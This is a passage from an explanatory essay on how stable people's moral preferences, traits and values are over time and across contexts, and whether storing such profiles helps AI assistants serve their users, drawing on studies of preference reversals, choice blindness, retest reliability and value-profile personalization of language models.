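This reply keeps the idea of a stable personality but gives up the context-free score. It also makes contexts harder to define, because Mischel and Shoda distinguish the situation as an outsider would describe it from what it means to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reacts defensively to criticism both at the bowling alley and at the office. A system that sorted this person's behaviour by location would miss that criticism prompted the reaction in both places.

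### Preferences that depend on the question

Even an if-then pattern assumes that people have settled tendencies. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found reason to doubt this in their studies of gambling. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. This work led to the view that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they construct one when asked, and the kind of question affects what they construct.

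*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) tested whether moral judgments reverse in the same way. The study used an invented cancer and nine pairs of treatment programmes. In each pair, one programme saved more patients and the other prevented an unpleasant symptom, such as mouth sores. Some participants chose which programme was more ethical to fund, and some rated how ethical it was to fund each one. Others did a matching task, filling in a missing survival rate to make both programmes equally ethical.

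Suppose programme A saves 50% of patients, and programme B saves 44% but prevents the sores. In the matching task, A's figure is left blank, and a participant writes that A would have to save 47% to be as ethical as B. Since A saves 50%, this answer implies that the participant considers A more ethical. If the same person picks B when asked to choose, their preference has reversed.

The first study kept 149 of 251 participants after a comprehension check. They favoured the programme that saved more lives in 85% of pairs when matching, but in only 60% when choosing or rating, which gave similar results. Lemli and Landy think that matching draws attention to numbers, while the other tasks let a vivid symptom have more influence.

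In the second study, 138 students did the matching task and one of the other tasks at least 13 days apart. They favoured the life-saving programme in 59% of pairs when matching and in 44% when doing the other task. For eight of the nine pairs, 40% to 49% of responses reversed between tasks. The ninth is excluded here because its published percentages add up to 111%. Across the eight, an average of about 29% of responses reversed in the predicted direction and 16% in the opposite one. If the task made no difference, both directions should be about equally common, so the task accounts for a net shift of only about 12 percentage points. Much of the remaining inconsistency may come from people changing their answers over two weeks, which the study couldn't measure because nobody did the same task twice.

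None of the Big Five traits significantly predicted who would reverse. Students who did better on a short test of analytic thinking reversed somewhat less often, with a correlation of −.25.

A third study, with 126 participants, compared rating programmes side by side with rating them one at a time. People rated the life-saving programmes as more ethical when they saw both kinds side by side, but rated the two about equally when they saw them one at a time, so the preference disappeared rather than reversed. Half of the original participants had failed the comprehension check, but including them made no real difference to the result.

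Lemli and Landy note that their findings apply mainly to unfamiliar choices, since people are more consistent about things they have decided many times. Ruth's rule about checkouts may therefore be fairly safe from such effects, while her views on a type of carbon project she has never heard of are not. A designer could also ask questions that resemble the decision the assistant will face. "Would you pay this 20-euro charge?" is closer to the choice on a booking page than "What is the most you would pay?", which, on Lemli and Landy's account, would make her think harder about the number.

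The order of questions also affects people's answers. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave people moral dilemmas in different orders. Those who first considered pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others tended to judge diverting the trolley towards one person more harshly. Professional philosophers showed the effect too, and the order influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among philosophers again in 2015, even when they encouraged the philosophers to reflect before answering.

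### Choice blindness

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed the moral opinions people had recorded on paper. They gave 160 people in a park a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles adapted from Forsyth's EPQ, and the rest rated current issues such as government surveillance of email.

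When participants turned over the first page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard. This exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the participant's original ratings. Someone who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now appeared to have agreed that it can't be. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were reversed.

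Participants noticed 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of the reversals on current issues, counting those they mentioned only when the researchers explained the trick. 69% missed at least one. Independent raters who read the transcripts judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed reversals of stronger ratings more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

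These results raise doubts about stored EPQ scores, but people who miss a reversal may still have an opinion. They have good reason to trust their own marks on a form, and they can easily think of arguments for a view they seem to have expressed. Hall and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the statements again afterwards, so we don't know how many had actually changed their minds. Researchers have also replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, as Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*.

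Choice blindness also weakens a common safeguard. Flanigan and Si would let users read and correct their own records, but a user who sees a wrong entry may accept it and explain why it is right.

### Storing a choice with its context

If choices depend on context, a profile can record the context along with the choice. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal model for doing this, building on Exosoul's scenarios and the 2024 account of moral preferences as dispositions. One intended use, almost the same as Ruth's case, is an assistant that automatically selects a contribution to cutting carbon when its user books a train ticket.

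In one scenario, a person passes a park with ripe fruit on the trees. The model represents this setting as a list of true-or-false features, and here private property, no observers and an open gate are all true. The designer rates both possible actions from 1 to 5 on the four considerations from Exosoul's questionnaire. The user then chooses an action and rates her reasons on the same scales.

| | Consequences for others | Consequences for oneself | Social norms | Personal experience |
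|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's rating of taking fruit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Designer's rating of leaving it | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| User's reasons for taking fruit | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Next, the model checks whether the user's reasons fit the action. It adds up the smaller number in each column and divides by the sum of the larger numbers. For taking fruit, this gives (1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12, or .75. This is above the example's threshold of .70, so the model stores a disposition that the user tends to choose the action rated 1, 4, 1 and 3 when given these two options in this setting.

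Those are the designer's numbers. The model uses the user's own reasons only as a check, and a user with unexpected reasons can fail it. Suppose another user takes a piece of fruit because it would otherwise rot, and rates her reasons 4, 2, 3 and 5. The similarity is 7/16, or .44, so the model stores nothing about her. Her reason is not strange, since Donati and colleagues suggest that more people might take fruit if it were lying on the ground. They allow designers to change the threshold, but a lower one would also let in careless answers.

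The model can represent some changes in preference that a fixed ranking can't. Someone may prefer an apple to a peach when there is also a pear, but prefer the peach when there isn't. The profile can store both choices because each disposition belongs to a particular setting and set of options. Likewise, Ruth might pay 20 euros when the only alternative is paying nothing, but choose to pay 10 when the airline offers that too.

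The difficulty comes when no stored setting matches the new one exactly. Donati and colleagues suggest several rules, including using the setting that differs in the fewest features, but leave the choice to designers and users. Counting features treats them all as equally important. Moving the fruit to a public park and having the owner watch each change one feature, but the two changes could have very different effects on what people do.

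Comparing actions raises the same problem. In Exosoul's post-office scenario, the designer rates helping the clerk 5, 2, 4 and 1. An assistant may later have to decide whether to swap its user's place in a queue with that of someone in a wheelchair. The designer rates the swap 4, 4, 4 and 5, so the similarity between the two actions is 11/18, or .61. Whether the assistant infers that a user who would help the clerk would also want the swap depends on a cut-off that nobody has derived from people's behaviour.

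Donati and colleagues assume that people act consistently in similar scenarios, and that when a helpful person acts selfishly, something has interfered. Doris would object that the interference may explain most of the behavior. Donati and colleagues collected no data, so their model has not been tested on a case that could show who is right. They also changed the fruit scenario's wording from "steal some" to "grab one". The change did not matter without participants, but it could easily affect real people's answers.

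### Separate rankings for robots

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* describes a simpler kind of profile, in which users rank each consideration from 1 to 5 separately for each context. The robot counts only the considerations that apply at the moment. In the main example, a robot in a mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to a pharmacy.

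The robot adds up the ranks from each person's point of view. Alice's profile gives 4 to people with a small child, 3 to urgency and 2 to elderly people, so it favours her by 7 to 2. Bob's profile gives the same three factors 5, 3 and 4, so even his own profile favours Alice by 8 to 4, and the robot carries on with her.

In a simulation with ten invented users, the robot made the expected decision in all 90 cases. The researchers had worked out the expected decisions by hand from the same profiles, so the result confirms that the software follows the profiles but doesn't show whether real people would accept its decisions. The simulation covered only one context, so it didn't test whether separate rankings for each context work better than a single one.

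### More answers, and someone to sort them

Context-dependent profiles need far more information than general ones. Five true-or-false features of a situation can describe 32 contexts, and ten can describe 1,024, but Exosoul's questionnaire has 13 scenarios. A robot that asks users to rank six considerations would need 60 ranks from each user to cover ten contexts.

Splitting a user's answers by context also makes each context's average less reliable. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, the average of all 20 answers has a reliability of .87, but with five answers in each of four contexts, each average has a reliability of only .63. Separate averages are worth having only if context explains enough of the variation to make up for this loss, as it would for Ruth and Owen in the example of planned and hurried bookings. A system could compromise by starting with the user's overall average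 in every context and adjusting it as answers from that context accumulate.

However, designers can't determine which contexts belong together just by collecting more answers. Donati and colleagues acknowledge that finer distinctions describe each choice better but apply to fewer new choices. Designers will probably start with categories that are easy to record, such as work trips and holidays. An assistant that sorted Ruth's flights this way could observe her bookings for years without learning her rule about checkouts, unless someone had also recorded at what point in the booking the charge appeared.

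## Whether people give the same answers when asked again

People sometimes answer an identical question differently a week later, so even an assistant with a complete record of Ruth's bookings and their contexts could not predict her perfectly. Lemli and Landy's second study could not measure this, but other researchers have asked people the same questions again after intervals of a few minutes to several years.

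When someone gives a different answer the second time, they may have changed, or their answers may be partly random. Asking twice isn't enough to tell which, but asking a third time can help. Random error lowers the correlation between any two occasions by about the same amount, whether they are a week or a decade apart. Lasting change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation more as the interval grows.

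### Traits over several years

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) compiled 3,217 test-retest correlations from 152 long-term studies. For an interval of 6.7 years, the average correlation rose from .31 in childhood to .54 in the college years and .64 at age 30, then levelled off at about .74 between ages 50 and 70. If scores follow bell curves, a 30-year-old has about a 72% chance of scoring in the same half of the group on a trait nearly seven years later, and a 60-year-old about 77%. A designer who relies on traits should therefore retest younger users more often. Researchers disagree about whether stability falls again in old age, and *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) examined how much the answer depends on the method used.

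Both real change and random measurement error lower these correlations. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, medical students answered a Big Five questionnaire in their first, third and sixth years. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was .675 between the first and third years, .692 between the third and sixth, and .564 between the first and sixth. If the scores contained no random error and the changes in the two periods were unrelated, the correlation between the first and sixth years would be about .675 × .692 = .47. The actual correlation is higher, which suggests that error is part of the reason these correlations fall below 1.

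Under a simple model, the reliability of the scores, meaning the correlation between two sittings if nobody changed, is .675 × .692 / .564, or about .83. Dividing .564 by .83 gives a correlation of .68 between the students' error-free scores over six years. This estimate is rough because the number of students differed between comparisons. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), a blog post about a large German household survey, cites a model with a similar figure. In that model, which is based on several smaller studies, about 70% of the variation that isn't random error is permanent, so error-free scores would still correlate at about .70 after decades.

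Average scores can also change, which a correlation doesn't measure. The medical students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over the six years, so a first-year profile would underestimate how agreeable most of them were by the end. Their conscientiousness fell by 0.25 standard deviations. In *When Friends’ and Society’s Expectations Collide*, which followed students through four years of college, conscientiousness rose and agreeableness did not change significantly. Because different groups change in different directions, a designer can't correct old profiles by adding the same amount to every score. Bleidorn (2021) concludes that researchers still know little about when, why and how traits change.

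*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a more recent meta-analysis, found that narrow traits were less stable than broad ones and maladaptive traits less stable than adaptive ones. If this applies to narcissism and Machiavellianism, Exosoul's first profiles would be less reliable over time, because those were two of the three traits that best separated "virtuous" from "opportunist" students.

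Users may not expect their scores to go out of date. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various aspects of life change over the lifespan. Respondents rated the Big Five among the least changeable. A user who sees a trait score from five years ago in her profile might therefore leave it without wondering whether it still fits.

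### Basic values and moral foundations

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* gives only moderate support for the idea that values are at least as stable as traits, which supporters of questionnaire profiles often assume. It includes data on Germans who were 21 on average in 1990, and tracks four broad groups of their values until 2016. Between the first two surveys, the correlations were .55 for openness to change, .46 for conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and .43 for self-enhancement (power and achievement). Between the last two, they were .65, .72 and .64. The fourth group, self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), was the most important to participants on average, but their relative standing on it was the least stable at first.

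The rise fits the pattern for traits, but ageing may not explain all of it, because the later surveys included many more people. These scores are for broad groups of values. A single value such as care for nature would probably be less stable, since the PVQ has only three items for it.

The evidence on values is thinner than the evidence on traits. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies compare people of different ages at one time, which can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Few studies have followed the same adults over time, and most of those lasted between three months and three years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which draws on 12 years of Dutch data, lists three possible causes of change suggested by Schwartz: physical decline, life events such as marriage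 or retirement, and events that affect a whole society, such as war or a pandemic. A user becoming a parent would be a reason for an assistant to ask about her values again.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) quotes retest correlations for moral foundations from two earlier papers, Graham and colleagues (2011) and Curry and colleagues (2019). The table adds the chance that a person would score in the same half both times.

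| Foundation | Graham and colleagues | Same half | Curry and colleagues | Same half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | 75% | .51 | 67% |
| Fairness | .68 | 74% | .46 | 65% |
| Loyalty | .69 | 74% | .62 | 71% |
| Authority | .71 | 75% | .59 | 70% |
| Purity | .82 | 81% | .75 | 77% |

Purity is the most stable foundation in both sets, and the two sets differ most on care and fairness. Most people probably rate care and fairness highly, so small changes in their answers could easily change how they rank against one another. A designer who read only the first paper would expect a fairness score to be much more stable over time than the second paper suggests.

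The alphas reported for Forsyth's idealism scale come from single sittings, so they don't measure whether scores are stable over time. A designer who wants to store scores from his idealism and relativism scales also needs retest correlations for the version in use, since dropping or translating items can change how stable the scores are.

### Judgments of the same dilemma

Agreeing with a general statement about harm is different from deciding whether to harm somebody in a particular case. In their own study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 adults, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second session so that participants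 would be less likely to recognise the stories.

| Dilemma | Retest correlation | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | .55 | 56% | 20% |
| Transplant | .61 | 30% | 8% |
| Footbridge | .72 | 48% | 10% |
| Baby | .74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average of all six | .66 | 49% | 14% |

The ratings that changed moved by almost two points on average, and those that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6. Only 5% of participants gave the same six ratings both times, but 46% never crossed the midpoint. A study that used one of these dilemmas to sort people by whether they would sacrifice one person to save five would therefore sort about one in seven differently a week later.

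The transplant dilemma had the fewest changed ratings but the second-lowest correlation. A correlation depends on differences between people, so if nearly everyone rejects the sacrifice, it can be low even when few ratings change. For an assistant that acts for one user, the share of judgments that reverse is usually more useful than the correlation.

Answers to dilemmas like these may be unusually unstable because the dilemmas are difficult by design. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their retest correlation of .66 with those of other measures, including two older tests of moral reasoning (.44 and .72), and found it was not unusual. The comparison is only suggestive, since the other studies used different scales and often longer intervals between tests. An earlier study of dilemmas by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of .66, but for each person's average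 over five yes-or-no answers. Averaging usually raises a correlation, so single answers in that study may have been less stable than .66 suggests.

### Whether people had reasons to change

Participants may have changed their answers because they had a week to think the dilemmas over or argue about them with a friend. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited them back for a third session, again six to eight days later, and 241 gave usable answers. Changes made for good reasons should usually last, but ratings that had changed between the first two sessions were more likely to change again than ratings that had stayed the same were to change (odds ratio 3.1, or about the difference between a 57% chance and a 30% chance). The odds ratio for judgments that reversed was 4.9.

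Participants also completed short tests of open-minded thinking, enjoyment of mental effort and the tendency to check an intuitive answer. None of these predicted who would change a rating, but two weakly predicted reversals, in opposite directions.

Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. Almost half (46.5%) had, and 16% said they had changed their minds about at least one dilemma as a result. This 16% accounted for 17% of the changed ratings between the first two sessions and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than anybody else.

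Reasoned change probably explains only a small part of the instability, although none of the three tests is conclusive. Someone who is still thinking may change position twice, and people's reports about why they changed are often inaccurate. The correlation also rose from .66 between the first two sessions to .74 between the last two. Participants may have been settling into a view or remembering their previous ratings better.

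### What a retest correlation means for types

A profile that stores a label is especially sensitive to small changes in a score. This calculation only illustrates how unstable Forsyth's four types would be if each scale had a retest correlation of .66, and its figures do not come from any study of the EPQ. It assumes that scores follow bell curves, that the two scales are unrelated, and that the median stays the same.

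Picture each person as a point on a chart, with the first idealism score running across and the second running up. Lines at the two medians divide the chart into quarters. If the scores were unrelated, half of the points would fall in the two quarters where a person is high both times or low both times. A positive correlation *r* stretches the cloud of points along the diagonal and moves more of them into those quarters, so the total share there is

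1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = .66 this gives .73, so 73% of people would stay on the same side of the median. To keep the same label, a person has to stay on the same side for relativism too, which gives .73 × .73, or about 53%.

| Retest correlation of each scale | Same side on one scale | Same one of four types |
|---|---|---|
| .00 | 50% | 25% |
| .50 | 67% | 44% |
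| .66 | 73% | 53% |
| .80 | 80% | 63% |
| .90 | 86% | 73% |

Even with a retest correlation of .90, which is excellent for a questionnaire, more than a quarter of users would receive a different label the second time. Most of them would have scores near a median and might have changed only one or two answers by a point. This is another reason to store the two scores rather than the label.

### Response stability in the kidney studies

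Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants judged each dilemma at most three times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some questions up to 20 times. Their participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. Cousins and colleagues later modelled many of these participants' choices.

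The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer to a repeated case. If an assistant showed Ruth the same booking ten times and she paid eight times, her response stability would be .80. The lowest possible value is .50, but someone who answered by flipping a coin ten times would average about .62, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. The measure can also make conflicting answers look rarer than they are, because at .80, two answers given on different occasions would disagree 32% of the time (2 × .80 × .20), not 20%.

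When nearly all participants favoured the same patient, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. For controversial pairs, which divided participants, they did so 86% to 90% of the time on average. The paper's abstract reports 10–18% instability on controversial cases, but its detailed results give 10–14%. Some people always chose the same patient in a controversial pair, while others chose each about equally often. Only 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second gave the 300 answers the analysis required, so the samples were small.

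The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and found that stability was higher when the model's scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of .43 for controversial pairs. The number of differences between the patients did not explain the instability, because participants were 99% stable on one pair that differed in all five features. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause either, because people in the second study took an average of 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer when they gave their less usual answer to a controversial pair.

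Close decisions give the most information about how a user weighs one feature against another, but the user's answers to them are also the most likely to be different next week. If Ruth would always pay 2 euros and never pay 200, asking her about those amounts would produce very stable answers but almost no information about the 20-euro charge.

### Model stability

People can change a few answers while following the same general rule. To examine the rule, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Model stability is the agreement between the predictions of the same person's models from different sessions.

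| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| A simulated person who always follows one rule | 88% | 89% |

These percentages come from random forests. Models fitted to the simulated person's answers agreed on fewer than 90% of pairs, even though the person's rule never changed, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule exactly. Models fitted to real people's answers agreed less often, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But the simulated person also never chose at random, so randomness in real people's choices could produce at least part of the gap even if nobody's rule changed.

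The difference of about six percentage points in the table probably understates how much better a model of Ruth from Monday matches Ruth on Friday than a stranger's model does. The researchers used only one session per model when they compared people with themselves, but all of a person's sessions when they compared different people. The extra data probably made the models of different people more accurate and raised the agreement between them.

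Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version of the study in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), with up to five sessions about two days apart and eight features for each patient. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was much lower when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

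Their measure of model stability corrects for chance agreement. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance agreement is 50%, stability is (.80 − .50) / (1 − .50), or .60. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions increased, with a correlation of −.12. Noise alone would not cause this decline, so it is better evidence of real change than low average stability would be, but the change over two weeks was small.

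Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures, which gave a group of 147 people who were stable on both and a group of 153 who were unstable on both. For neural networks trained on each person's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model was less accurate than the individual networks for every group.

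Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer to a hard case 80% of the time and departs from it at random, no model can predict more than 80% of those answers on average. Separately, change over time makes a model less accurate the longer someone uses it. In the group that was unstable on both measures, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. It rose less for the other participants.

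### Noise, fatigue, simpler rules and reasons

Participants who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when one feature explains all of a person's choices and highest when all eight matter equally. The decline has at least two plausible explanations. People may have tired of the task and used a shortcut, which would be a poor reason to change a profile. Or they may have worked out after many cases what mattered most to them, which might be a good reason to change it.

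The timing of the change could help to distinguish these explanations. Tired participants should use simpler rules towards the end of a session and return to more complex ones at the start of the next, whereas participants who have worked out their priorities should start the next session with the simpler rule. Boredom with the whole study would be harder to rule out, because it could also carry over between sessions.

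A third group of 55 people had unstable answers but relatively stable models. They continued to use many features, which is consistent with a settled but complicated way of deciding, applied with some noise. If Ruth thinks the good a 20-euro charge might do almost exactly balances its cost, she could pay on Monday and decline on Thursday without changing her priorities.

The results for people who were unstable on both measures are harder to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that the weights these participants gave to different features shifted more and more across sessions, with a correlation of .74. But their measure is a running total of all the shifts, so it can only go up. Noisy answers would also make the fitted weights change from one session to the next. The rising total therefore doesn't show that these participants were revising their moral views.

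Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a person changed, and they recommend also collecting reasons. Ruth might tell her assistant that she stopped paying after reading that the airline's projects had failed, which would mean that her beliefs about the facts had changed rather than how much she cares about nature. Stated reasons aren't fully reliable, though, since many participants in the choice blindness experiment readily explained opinions they had never expressed. Recording the reason when the user makes the choice would be safer than asking them to explain a discrepancy weeks later.

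### Asking more than once

The simplest remedy for noise is to ask on several occasions and average the answers. If single sittings have a retest correlation of .66 and the fluctuations are random, averages of two sittings would have a retest correlation of .80, and averages of five would have one of .91. In the example with four types, averaging would raise the chance of getting the same label from 53% to 63% with two sittings and 74% with five. Averaging works less well when people really change, because it mixes their old views with their new ones.

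Few users would put up with repeated questioning. In Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, even though each session took about 22 minutes and paid 12 dollars an hour. Those who stayed may also have been more careful than those who left, so ordinary users' answers could be less stable than the published figures suggest.

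An assistant could save effort by repeating only the questions a person is likely to answer differently. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that one session may be enough when a person's preferences are clear, and that researchers should repeat difficult questions when the stakes are high. The assistant would therefore ask Ruth again about charges close to the amount at which she stops paying.

Another remedy is to store the uncertainty in each person's answers. If scores are normally distributed and the retest correlation is .66, someone whose idealism score is one standard deviation above the median has an 81% chance of being above it next time. For someone only 0.2 standard deviations above, the chance is 57%. A profile that kept only labels would list both people as "high". For repeated choices, the profile could record that Ruth paid on six of eight occasions, though this would not settle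 how the assistant should act when her answers conflict.

Recording how stable people's answers are doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a measure of response stability to models that predicted kidney-allocation choices for a whole group. Accuracy rose in four of six comparisons and fell in two, always by less than one percentage point. Such a measure may be most useful for identifying which of the assistant's predictions are unreliable.

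### Best–worst scaling

A different kind of question can also reduce noise. In best–worst scaling, people see a few options at a time and pick the most and least important. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) tested the method on Schwartz's ten original values. Participants saw 11 sets of five or six values, arranged so that each value appeared six times in total and three times with every other value.

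A value's score is the number of times a person picks it as most important minus the number of times they pick it as least important, all divided by six. If Ruth picks universalism as most important three times and never as least important, its score is 3/6, or .50. Like centred PVQ scores, these scores show only her relative priorities.

One hundred people did the best–worst task twice, and 101 others ranked all ten values twice. Liang and colleagues compared each person's two lists using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of values in the same order both times minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged .69 for best–worst scaling and .47 for ranking. Without ties, about 38 of the 45 pairs would have kept their order with best–worst scaling, compared with about 33 with ranking.

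Rankings changed most in the middle of the list. The value in sixth place changed for 81% of people, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. Best–worst scaling allows two values to receive the same score, so it doesn't force people to separate values they care about equally.

The best–worst task was more reliable than ranking, but it took almost twice as long (8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6). Some of its greater reliability may come from collecting more answers. Participants also repeated the tasks within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the resulting profile would last for weeks. It compared best–worst scaling with ranking, not with the ratings the PVQ uses, and it included no moral cases.

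The wording of the values mattered more than the method. Some participants saw a name such as "benevolence" the first time and examples such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" the second, or the other way round. This lowered the average tau from .82 to .41 for best–worst scaling and from .55 to .31 for ranking. An assistant that rephrased its questions each time it updated Ruth's profile could therefore record a change in her priorities when only the wording had changed.

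## Whether a profile makes an AI system fit its user better

Even if Ruth gave the same answers for years, storing them would be worthwhile only if they improved what her assistant does. Researchers have tested this in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some check whether the assistant's output expresses the values in the profile. Some check whether the assistant can predict the person's own judgments. Others check whether the person is better served, for example by advice they are still glad they took a month later.

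An assistant can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it reads that Ruth cares about nature, so it recommends the carbon charge and writes warmly about forests. That reflects her values, but it mispredicts her choice if she would have declined because she distrusts the projects. If her distrust rests on an outdated news story, an assistant that correctly predicts her refusal may serve her less well than one that tells her what has changed.

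### Expressing the profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether a language model's advice can express a particular user's basic values. They chose 152 profiles, as different from one another as possible, from the PVQ answers of 959 Americans. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, each ending in an open request for advice. The researchers found such conflicts in 25% of the personal advice requests in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

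Most of a user's 19 value scores are irrelevant to any one request, so the method first selects two values. A model labels each value's relevance to the request, *r*, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this by the user's centred score for that value, *u*, and keeps the two values with the highest *s* = *u* × *r*.

Suppose a user called Nadia says she has to choose between going to her family's traditional New Year dinner and looking after a friend who has just had an operation. She adds that she could get some work done at the friend's flat. The numbers below are invented.

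| Value | Nadia's score (*u*) | Relevance (*r*) | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Self-direction | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Achievement | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Tradition | −0.6 | 1 | −0.60 |

The prompt instructs the model to emphasise benevolence and self-direction, and to play down up to two relevant values with negative scores, which here means tradition. The prompt omits achievement. It also omits care for nature, however high Nadia's score, because that value's relevance is 0. If every value has a relevance of 0, as in a request to convert euros into dollars, the method doesn't use the profile.

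GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, from 1 to 6. The researchers then calculated a rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile. If an answer to Nadia scored 5, 4, 2 and 3 on the values in the table, only the last two would be in the wrong order, and the correlation would be .80. The main experiments used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the model received | Average rank correlation | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
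|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | .13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .13 | 4.0 |
| The full value profile | .29 | 3.6 |
| The selected values | .37 | 3.8 |
| The selected values, plus activation steering | .48 | 3.2 |
| The selected values, plus trained adapters | .52 | 3.4 |

Activation steering adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal state while it writes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained here on pairs of answers in which only one answer strongly expresses the value. Both methods brought the answers closer to the profile, but a second model rated the reasoning in those answers as weaker. The four prompt-only methods ranked in the same order with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

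The gain from .29 to .37 suggests that a few relevant values are more useful than a complete list. But selecting values may not explain the whole gain, because the shorter prompt also includes explicit instructions about what to play down, and removing them made the fit worse.

The scoring is also rather circular. The relevance labels determine both which values the model should emphasise and which values count towards its score, so a model told to express benevolence scores higher when another model detects benevolence. The difference was much smaller when 51 people rated answers on the same six-point scale. The targeted values averaged 4.62 with the selected-value prompt and 4.44 without it.

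The fit was worst for values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these go against the model's cautious and prosocial defaults. If so, an ambitious user would get less faithful advice than a user whose main value is caring for others.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they are not trying to predict users' choices, which matters in Nadia's case. Benevolence, in Schwartz's sense, is concern for the people close to us, and both her family and her friend are close to Nadia. An answer could therefore match her profile perfectly whichever of them it favored.

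### Predicting the person's judgments

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of telling a model about a person, using existing ratings of, for example, whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model used this description to predict the person's other ratings. For comparison, the second model also made predictions from the ratings the first model had read, from the person's demographics, and with no personal information.

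The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved the second model's predictions of the person's answers, using the reduction in surprise. Surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If this probability is .50 with no information, .60 with the person's earlier ratings and .57 with the description, the surprise is 1.00, 0.74 and 0.81 bits. The ratings reduce surprise by 0.26 bits and the description reduces it by 0.19, so the description keeps about 72% of the usable information in the ratings.

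In the four large datasets, the best descriptions kept more than 70%. Demographics usually added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where they predicted answers better than the descriptions did. A designer who cares only about accuracy should therefore store the original answers. The advantage of a description is that the user can read and correct it.

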